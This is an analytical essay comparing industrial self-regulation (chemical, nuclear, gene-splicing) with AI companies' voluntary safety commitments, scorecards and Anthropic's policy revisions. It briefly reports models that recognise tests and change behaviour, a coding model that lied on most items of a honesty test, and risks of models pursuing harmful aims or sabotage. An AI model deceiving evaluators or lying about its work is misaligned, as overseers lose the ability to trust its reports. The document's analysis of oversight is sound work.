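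They took emissions data from the Toxic Release Inventory, a public database run by the US Environmental Protection Agency, and weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant would normally emit each year for its size and branch of the industry, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

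The companies that joined tended to be larger, better known and more polluting than others in their sector. They also improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, this gap was no longer statistically significant, so they were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm. But they found no evidence that it helped. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, and without non-members for comparison, observers could easily have credited Responsible Care with the drop.

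Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion using data on 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to between three and four years of lost progress.

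Companies choose whether to join, which makes it hard to compare members fairly with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain one way around this in an earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* Suppose local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has more reason to join the programme, but the pressure does not directly change what its plant in Louisiana emits. If pressure of this kind leads companies to join but makes no difference to emissions at their other plants, membership probably doesn't affect emissions either. The method assumes that lessons from one plant do not make it much cheaper to clean up another. They tested this, but it is a strong assumption for a large company with many engineers.

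The size of the effect is uncertain. In the study's draft, which used a smaller sample, members' plants did no better on average than comparable non-members' plants, and in several versions of the analysis their air pollution per employee was 7 to 9 percent worse. But in the raw figures members improved faster, with air pollution per employee falling by 11.8 percent a year, compared with 2.6 percent among non-members. This may be partly because members started out dirtier and had easier cuts to make. The case against Responsible Care therefore depends on comparing members' plants with similar non-members' plants, although neither version of the study found that the programme reduced pollution on average.

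### Sheltering behind a shared label

Joining an environmental programme might make a company pollute more. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked like insurance. Before the programme, companies answered their critics in different ways, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. Once all the companies had adopted the same principles, a weak company looked more like a strong one. After an accident or in a lawsuit, it could point to its membership as evidence that it had followed accepted practice. With less to fear from critics, it could spend less on cutting emissions.

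A label protects weak members only while outsiders find it hard to compare members' performance. The emissions reports were public, but King and Lenox had to do a good deal of statistical work to turn them into a fair ranking, and few customers or journalists would have attempted it. The data do not show managers' motives. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier by comparison than they were.

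Responsible Care did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and found that membership reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent. Matching members with similar non-members instead gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. Even the smaller figure implied savings of $180 million a year.

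A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while other people breathe most of its pollution. A company that already wants to prevent explosions can use good advice on how to do it, but advice on cutting pollution does little if the company would rather not pay for cleaner air.

### What outside certification changed

The association's members struggled to keep even their promise to be open with the public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a test in which campaigners telephoned 192 member facilities in 1992 and asked nine questions about their policies. Only 58 percent responded, and few of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the test two years later, only a quarter of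 the facilities were willing and able to give the information.

The programme had also lost much of its purpose. According to Quality Digest, 87 percent of Responsible Care went beyond legal requirements in 1988, but only 25 percent did by 2002, because the law had come to require much of what had been voluntary. That year the association approved compulsory certification by outside auditors. From 2005, companies had to obtain it and renew it every three years.

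Researchers have not found that third-party certification made much difference, although it should have addressed the main criticism of the programme. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities.

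The certification covered management practices, so a plant could presumably pass with good procedures and high emissions. Accidents may have been hard to reduce further because members had already made the easy improvements, or because other companies had caught up. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed that it can also matter who pays the auditor. Certification has a better record in some other programmes. Li and colleagues cite two studies in which factories certified to ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, improved their performance. Outside checks can help, but a company that passes one has not necessarily reduced the harm it does.

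### The nuclear operators' institute

The American nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's book based on well over one hundred interviews, credits INPO with transforming an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. The title refers to the plants' owners, because a serious accident at any one plant could turn the public against all of them.

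INPO's methods were much more intrusive than those of Responsible Care. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry, described these methods in 2011. A team of about 20 people inspected each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years. The team included permanent staff and peers on loan from the industry, who could not come from the company under inspection. The inspectors spent two weeks on site and several more on preparation and analysis. Many of them ran reactors, so they knew where to look for problems.

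Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 nuclear utilities in a private room and revealed every site's grade, from 1 (best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant shutting the plant down, though no site had received one since the late 1980s.

INPO had no legal authority. Only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did, and it carried out its own inspections and could fine a utility, according to the General Accounting Office (GAO) in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). Rees called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". NRC inspectors based at the plants had to read INPO's reports, and INPO told the NRC when it found serious problems at a plant. King and Lenox mention two cases in which INPO gave the NRC its assessment, one of which ended with a shutdown order.

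Insurance added a financial reason to cooperate. INPO sent its reports to the utilities' mutual insurer, which covered damaged property and the cost of replacement power. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, lists insurance rates among the things that made it work. The nuclear power blogger Devanney goes further and argues that the industry created INPO because a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, had made the plants' owners insurers of each other. In Devanney's view, a plant outside INPO would have been nearly impossible to insure. This account of the industry's motives is opinionated, but shared liability would give each utility a reason to care how the others trained their operators.

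INPO's success is harder to prove than Responsible Care's disappointing record. Every nuclear utility joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC was tightening its own rules after the same accident. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger describe this as a general problem with studying codes in concentrated industries. Rees's interviews are good evidence of how INPO put pressure on utilities, but they can't show how much of the improvement would have happened without INPO.

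The public also learned little from INPO's inspections. The institute told GAO that publishing its reports would make utilities defensive and less candid. That may be true, but in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC decided not to issue a public notice about a safety problem because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the NRC issue such notices anyway.

Elsewhere, governments have let voluntary schemes replace regulation, with worse results. The Deepwater Horizon commission cites a 2004 programme in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated their exposure to falling house prices.

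### When companies keep a promise to police themselves

A regulator can support a code by watching companies or by threatening them, and the two do not seem to work equally well. Under an EPA policy, companies that report their own violations can have some penalties reduced or waived if they commit to checking themselves in future. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act to see which ones kept that commitment.

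Facilities were more likely to keep their commitment if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law. Short told the Stanford Social Innovation Review, for *Virtue or Else*, that coercion turns a question of honesty into a game of cat and mouse. Another, less psychological explanation is that regulators probably threaten companies they already distrust, and those companies may be bad at keeping promises for reasons unrelated to the threat.

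A companion study, Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution on average. The improvement came from facilities with clean records, and the study found no evidence of improvement at facilities with a history of problems. Regulators also reduced their scrutiny of self-policing facilities, which makes sense for those with clean records but could be a mistake for the rest.

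Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace enforcement based on deterrence, so these results do not mean that penalties are unnecessary. An inspector who visits often can also punish the violations he finds, and in the penalty formula for two competing companies, a higher chance of detection has the same effect as a larger fine. A regulator of AI companies would probably do better to inspect all of them routinely than to wait for a scandal and then extract a promise from the company responsible.

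### The pause in gene-splicing research

Scientists have occasionally stopped dangerous work without a regulator requiring it. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape from a laboratory and spread disease, so they asked researchers everywhere to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that used DNA from animal viruses.

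The pause appears to have held for about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. They advised against the most dangerous experiments.

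Funding rules then replaced the voluntary pause. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines for the laboratories it supported. Scientists who ignored them could lose grants, as Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, did after using recombinant DNA on two patients in 1980 without the required approval. The guidelines did not bind companies that spent their own money, although many followed them.

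The pause was easier to keep than most voluntary commitments. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and their leaders knew each other and relied on the same journals and funders. The letter covered only some experiments and proposed a conference to decide what came next, so nobody had to give up a line of research indefinitely. Commercial interest was growing, and Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique during the pause, but there was nothing to sell yet. The first drug made this way, human insulin, did not reach patients until the 1980s. The seven-month pause would have been a much larger sacrifice if a rival had been about to launch the drug in the autumn of 1974.

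### Which of these conditions frontier AI shares

| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | Gene-splicing pause | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few participants | No, about 180 companies | Yes, 26 utilities by 2011 | Yes, a small academic field | Yes at the frontier, but others follow |
| Common reputation | Strong | Very strong | Fairly strong | Partial |
| Authority in reserve | The EPA, but not to enforce the code | The NRC, with inspectors at the plants | Research funders, from 1976 | Some new laws, but no equivalent of the NRC |
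| Weak commercial pressure | No | Mostly | Yes | No |

Frontier AI most resembles nuclear power in having few companies. Their chief executives could meet privately and compare grades, as the utilities' executives did. The group would have to include developers in other countries and those that release models for anyone to download. Otherwise, its members would have a good excuse for doing less.

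AI companies partly share a reputation. A disaster at one could bring strict laws for all, and the public might not care whose model was responsible. But an AI company can also gain customers from a rival's accident. The utilities that founded INPO mostly sold electricity in their own territories, so they had little to gain from each other's accidents and could share what they knew about running a reactor safely. No law makes AI companies pay for each other's accidents. A legislature could create such shared liability, which might encourage cooperation more than another statement of common values would.

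Peer inspection would be awkward for the same reason. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* gave two objections to copying INPO in oil drilling: joint action by competitors raises antitrust concerns, and companies would worry about exposing proprietary information. Both objections apply to AI. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic's safety tests would probably learn a good deal about Anthropic's next model.

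A company can adopt some safeguards without its rivals' help. Between 1915 and 1963, the US Navy lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat. After the USS *Thresher* sank in 1963, the Navy assigned cost and schedule, design approval, and safety enforcement to separate groups. The Deepwater Horizon commission reported in 2011 that the Navy had not lost a submarine certified under the new system. An AI company could divide authority in the same way, but it would face pressure to sell its products before competitors did, which the Navy did not.

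AI also lacks anything like the Toxic Release Inventory. King and Lenox noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because companies don't have to report what they do in a form outsiders can compare. If the authorities that receive incident reports under new AI laws publish enough detail to compare companies, researchers may eventually be able to tell whether companies that sign pledges are safer than those that don't.

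## How well AI companies have kept their published commitments

Researchers who want to know whether AI companies keep their promises rely mostly on what the companies publish about themselves, because they have nothing like the chemical industry's emissions data. They have most closely studied the promises that the White House obtained in 2023. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed in July of that year. Eight more signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

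The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company just behind the leader could have argued that it had no obligations. The September version fixed this by covering any model more powerful than the company's own best. Neither version assigned anyone to check what the companies did.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the eight commitments. A company got a point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence for it. Leaks and news reports did not count. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed 76 percent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

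The average score was 52 percent. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, Google at 77 and Microsoft at 73. Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, scored lowest at 13 percent.

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Have staff and outside experts try to make models misbehave | 35% |
| Information sharing | Tell other companies and governments about risks | 53% |
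| Model weight security | Protect unreleased models from theft | 17% |
| Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Watermarking | Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Publish models' abilities, limits and test results | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | Study harms such as bias, and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as cancer and climate change | 35% |

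Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards.

One indicator for weight security was "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a system for catching employees who might steal or leak a model. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic the point because its Responsible Scaling Policy indicated that it had one. They found no evidence of one at OpenAI, which got zero. Nvidia also got zero because, although it sold this kind of protection to customers, it did not clearly disclose using it internally. Palantir got the point automatically because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not build frontier models.

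OpenAI may well have had a programme without disclosing it, since companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a zero on any of the other seven could mean that a company broke the commitment or that it kept it without publishing evidence. Anthropic received its point on the basis of a policy document, not a test of whether its programme would catch a thief.

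Automatic points also affect the averages. If Palantir keeps its three points for weight security, the average for that commitment rises from 17 to 23 percent. The high score for watermarking is partly due to companies that make no audio or images but received full marks. Nvidia scored 50 percent overall, but would have scored 42 percent (11 of 26 points) without the watermarking commitment. The overall average varies within the published paper, from 52 to 54 percent.

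Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information about risks with the government. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Membership may have helped, but the forum also includes the biggest developers, which have the most staff to write reports.

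### Grades for safety frameworks

Most of the White House indicators measured only whether a company did something. A safety framework should go further and specify how much risk the company will accept and who can stop a release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) counts 20 companies that promised, at or after a 2024 summit in Seoul, to publish such a framework, and 12 of them had done so by December 2025.

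Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded those 12 frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0 percent on a criterion it did not mention, 50 percent if it covered the subject moderately well but with important gaps, and 100 percent if it met the highest possible standard. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

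Among the 12 companies' frameworks, Anthropic's scored highest at 34 percent, followed by OpenAI's at 33. The median was 18 percent, and Cohere's scored lowest at 8. These scores are low, but the criteria describe what mature industries do after decades of accidents, and nobody expected a two-year-old policy to match that. It is more useful to compare the scores with what AI companies have already shown they can do. A framework that copied the best provision any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

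The gap was widest in risk governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail anything like an executive responsible for risk. Appointing such an executive requires no scientific advance, so the difficulty of AI research doesn't easily explain this gap. It is a more plausible explanation for the companies' low scores on risk analysis, where even the best existing provisions combined would score only 39 percent.

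SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in SaferAI's ratings. SaferAI discloses this and publishes its reasoning for all 780 scores, so critics can check whether it was too generous.

Assessments can also rank the same companies differently. Stelling and colleagues scored Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, 21 percent to 20, because Meta's framework described more concretely how a disaster might unfold. AI Lab Watch, which also considered research and other safety work, gave DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. The broader measure is probably more useful for deciding which company to trust, but a regulator who wants to hold a company to its word needs to know what the company committed to in its framework.

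### Grading the system of oversight

Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, assessed six systems of oversight, from the rules on sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of AI companies. For each one, Rost asked:

- whether it gives public reasons that the people it governs could accept
- whether an independent body can demand explanations and impose consequences
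- whether outsiders can correct or halt the AI system
- whether the people affected can challenge decisions
- whether the right level of government or organisation has the authority
- whether it would keep working under stress.

Rost describes voluntary commitments as the weakest of the six institutional designs. American regulation of AI medical devices received a "strong" rating on accountability (the other possible ratings were adequate, strained and failing) because the regulator sees the evidence and can question the manufacturer or order a recall.

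Across the sample, public justification and the power to challenge decisions were most consistently under strain. Correction and resilience seemed to depend more on how well the institution was designed, which is mildly encouraging because institutions can be redesigned. But Rost did all the ratings alone. The most capable AI systems in the sample also tended to have the weakest institutions, so the study cannot separate their effects.

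Rost's comparison of the two ends of the sample also shows a limit of scorecards. If the maker of the sentencing software published its formula, any competent statistician could check it. But frontier models sometimes recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. A company could therefore publish every test result honestly and earn full marks, and outsiders still would not know how its model would behave in use.

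### The 2026 assessments

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, cites both the White House scoring and SaferAI's grading. According to Gallagher's summary in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the report concludes that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025, but that nobody can yet be sure how well these work and outside assessments of compliance are still limited.

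The most recent broad scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July. Seven outside experts graded nine companies from A to F in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators up to June 3. Anthropic again came first, with a C+. No company scored above a D+ in existential safety, which means preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | White House commitments, to end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework, 2025 (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall safety, July 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
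|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | No framework | F |

None of these figures measures the percentage of promises a company has kept. Companies get credit in the index for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence, whether or not they promised to do either. The reviewers chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed or is an average of B's and D's. The index also uses SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks and draws on its evidence, so the two are not fully independent.

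The index is more informative about how promises have changed. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement. Yet Anthropic, which removed its pause clause in February 2026, got the same overall grade as it had the previous winter. Because a company can't break a promise it has withdrawn, a score based only on compliance might even have gone up.

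### What happened when promises became inconvenient

Average scores are a poor guide to what companies do on the few occasions when keeping a promise would delay a product. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, keeps a public record of changes to AI companies' safety policies and of apparent breaches. Gallagher's article for the group describes cases at four companies and includes some of the companies' replies.

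xAI provides the clearest example of a broken commitment. It missed its own deadline of May 10, 2025 for a final safety framework (Çelebi, 2025, *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*). The framework it published in August barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. According to Gallagher, xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. That answer would be reasonable if the rule had exempted coding models from the start, but Gallagher mentions no such exemption, and a coding agent that lies about its work could do considerable damage.

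In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" in cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against the model acting on aims its developers did not intend, and that OpenAI's measures fell short. OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, thought the wording was clear.

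According to Fortune (2026), The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release. This criticism holds even if OpenAI was right about what it had meant by them. A company that finds an ambiguity in its own safety rule just before a launch has a strong incentive to choose the reading that allows the launch, and no outside body could rule on the question before the release.

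Whether Google kept its commitment depends on facts that outsiders could not see. Google promised in its framework to run new evaluations after any "material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 percent on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson said that the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later added that Google had done further safety tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, Google's first answer was misleading, though Google may have run the new evaluations and failed only to publish them.

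A more common complaint is that companies publish safety reports late. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had published its safety report on the Deep Research tool weeks after the launch, and described a similar dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document to comply with the law and kept its more detailed policy voluntary. Gallagher says the legal document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. This arrangement broke no commitment, so a list of broken promises would omit it. It may still matter more than a late report, because it limits what a regulator can enforce.

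The Midas Project looks for failures, and nobody seems to have counted the releases for which a company ran every promised test on time. Readers therefore cannot tell from its record whether breaches are typical. The group is also a critic of the companies, and a short summary of a company's reply may leave out the company's best points.

### What the scores cannot measure

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their grading takes frameworks at face value. xAI could still earn credit for promising to share evaluation results, even though it later released Grok 4 without the usual report. A company can also earn credit for setting a danger threshold so high that no model will reach it until the danger is already real.

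Vague promises cause a different problem. The White House commitments included "protecting children", and Meta got the point for working with child-protection organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also did things that worked against them, a test that any large company would find hard to fail. xAI's 50 percent limit on lying, by contrast, gave critics a number to check. If journalists and campaigners count only breaches, they will punish companies that make precise promises and reward those that only promise to take safety seriously.

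It is hardest to find out what the companies would have done if they had promised nothing. The first seven companies to sign the White House commitments scored an average of 69 percent, and the next eight averaged 45 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, their higher scores partly reflect how easy the promises were for them to make. Part of the search for evidence also went back to the beginning of 2023, months before any company had signed.

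All 16 companies in the White House study had signed the commitments, so it could not compare companies that signed with companies that didn't, as the studies of Responsible Care compared members with non-members. Researchers could partly fix this by using the same 30 indicators to score developers that never signed, and by recording when each company started each practice. If a company was already rewarding people for finding flaws before the talks began, for instance, that practice could not be a result of the White House commitments.

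## Commitments one company makes alone

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, counting small revisions. The versions show how one company revised a safety promise as the time to keep it approached. Anthropic (2023) introduced the first version as a "public commitment to a concrete framework" for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that directly causes thousands of deaths. In the same sentence, it warned that the framework "will evolve over time". Much of the later dispute over the policy is about whether people were entitled to rely on the commitment or on the warning that it would change.

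### The promise to pause

The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and the stricter ASL-3 covered models that could, for example, help someone create a biological weapon. If a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause development and deployment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, call this a pause commitment but note that people disagree about how strong it ever was.

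In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic publicly said it would not "train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Most readers would take that to mean Anthropic would stop if it had to, whatever anyone else did.

Under a footnote in the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The example given was a clearly bad actor whose reckless development would soon cause a global catastrophe, and whom AI could help to stop. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much wider. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

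In a competitive industry, a rival will often have a similar model and weaker safeguards. So from 2024 the promise depended on what other companies did, although Anthropic's summary of it still sounded unconditional.

### What the promise changed while it stood

Anthropic credits the policy with leading it to develop stronger safeguards. The clearest example is its classifiers, software that blocks content on chemical and biological weapons, which staff built to meet the ASL-3 standard and switched on in May 2025. The company had hoped the policy would be an "internal forcing function" that led staff to treat safeguards as a requirement for launching a model, and in this case that seems to have happened.

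The evidence for this comes from Anthropic itself, which had other reasons to build classifiers, since an attack planned with its chatbot would be a disaster for the company. But its account is fairly believable, partly because Anthropic admits in the same announcement what the policy failed to achieve. The policy also helps explain the timing. Anthropic turned the safeguards on while still unsure whether its models had crossed the threshold, and a company without a written rule could easily have waited for better evidence.

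Anthropic failed to meet some smaller commitments earlier. In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. It had completed one set of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best, an omission that can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed work. The delay was trivial and the reason for the extension was sensible, but Anthropic could lengthen a deadline it had missed without anyone else's agreement.

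Anthropic also narrowed its security standard in May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3. The standard no longer required Anthropic to protect its models from theft by sophisticated insiders, whereas previously it had excluded only insiders working for a state. Anthropic explains in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a single trick for getting round the safeguards was more likely to cause this than an employee stealing the model. This reasoning may well be correct, but a company should expect some suspicion when it decides that a requirement is unnecessary just as the requirement comes into force.

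The policy's largest effect may have been its influence on others. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted similar frameworks and note that these became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the companies copied the general idea more readily than its details, judging by the median score of 18 percent that SaferAI's graders gave to safety frameworks in 2025.

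Anthropic says it was able to implement ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost. So while its pause commitment was in force, the company apparently never had to choose between honoring it and keeping up with its rivals.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic removed the pause commitment in version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026. It also separated what it plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry.

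The two lists differ most for the most capable models. Once AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that even attackers backed by a powerful state could not use its models, or stolen copies of them, to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plans are less demanding. They include ambitious security research projects, central records of all its critical AI development, and systematic tests of how its models behave. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

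Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added two kinds of publication. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists non-binding goals that the company grades itself on, and it has met some of them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company aimed to build, by January 2027, an internal method for finding ways around its weapons classifiers that was at least as good as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined, and it completed this in October 2026. This suggests that a company can take a non-binding goal seriously, at least when the goal doesn't require it to hold back a product.

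The other new document is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. It covers the company's public models and some that only its staff use, and in it Anthropic must explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has more than sixty pages on the danger that a model with harmful aims might act on them. Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviewed the assessment, and those pages include its review.

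Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argues that if one developer paused and the others did not, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In Gan's illustrative race, a lab that slowed down alone still reduced the risk of catastrophe, but it also greatly reduced its own chance of leading. Anthropic's argument therefore also depends on the claim that safety research at a leading company is worth more than the risk the company would avoid by slowing down. That could be true, but any developer could make the same argument, since each can probably name a competitor it considers less careful.

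Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, also defended it by pointing to incentives. As Williams and Freund explain his argument, the old policy required very burdensome safeguards, or even a pause, at the higher capability thresholds. Anthropic therefore had a reason not to declare that it had reached them, which could mislead the public about the risk. Karnofsky added that sufficient regulation did not look likely, and that some of the strictest security standards could not yet be met.

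Anthropic's old policy set a threshold at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing harmful aims of its own. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but said that this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one. Anthropic no longer promises to give the explanation that the old threshold required, although it did publish a report on sabotage risk for Opus 4.6 to keep a separate promise it made when it launched Claude Opus 4.5.

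This sequence fits Karnofsky's account of distorted incentives. It also fits a less flattering but compatible account, that the company dropped a rule because it would soon have had to obey it.

### From a high default to a low one

Version 3.0 also contains promises that depend on competitors, and these are close to the "I will if you will" commitment in the two-company game:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety. The obligation ends if it loses its lead.
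- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will match them, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

In many cases, Anthropic concedes, it won't have enough information to know whether these conditions apply.

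Under its old policy, Anthropic began with high safeguards and could lower them if competitors fell short. It now begins with lower safeguards and must raise them only if it has a clear lead or its competitors are also being careful. The two policies might often produce the same result if every company could see its rivals' safeguards. But when Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing, which is probably most of the time, the old policy favoured keeping the high safeguards, while the new one allows it to continue with the lower ones.

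### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Williams and Freund say their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that releases a model after promising to pause would face public anger and perhaps regulation. They expect a much weaker reaction if a company admits in a Risk Report that the risk is too high and then justifies going ahead. An actual pause could also have convinced governments that the danger was serious.

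They became more positive as they studied the new policy. In their view, Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than commitments the company won't follow. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also value the new reports, although the company still chooses its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

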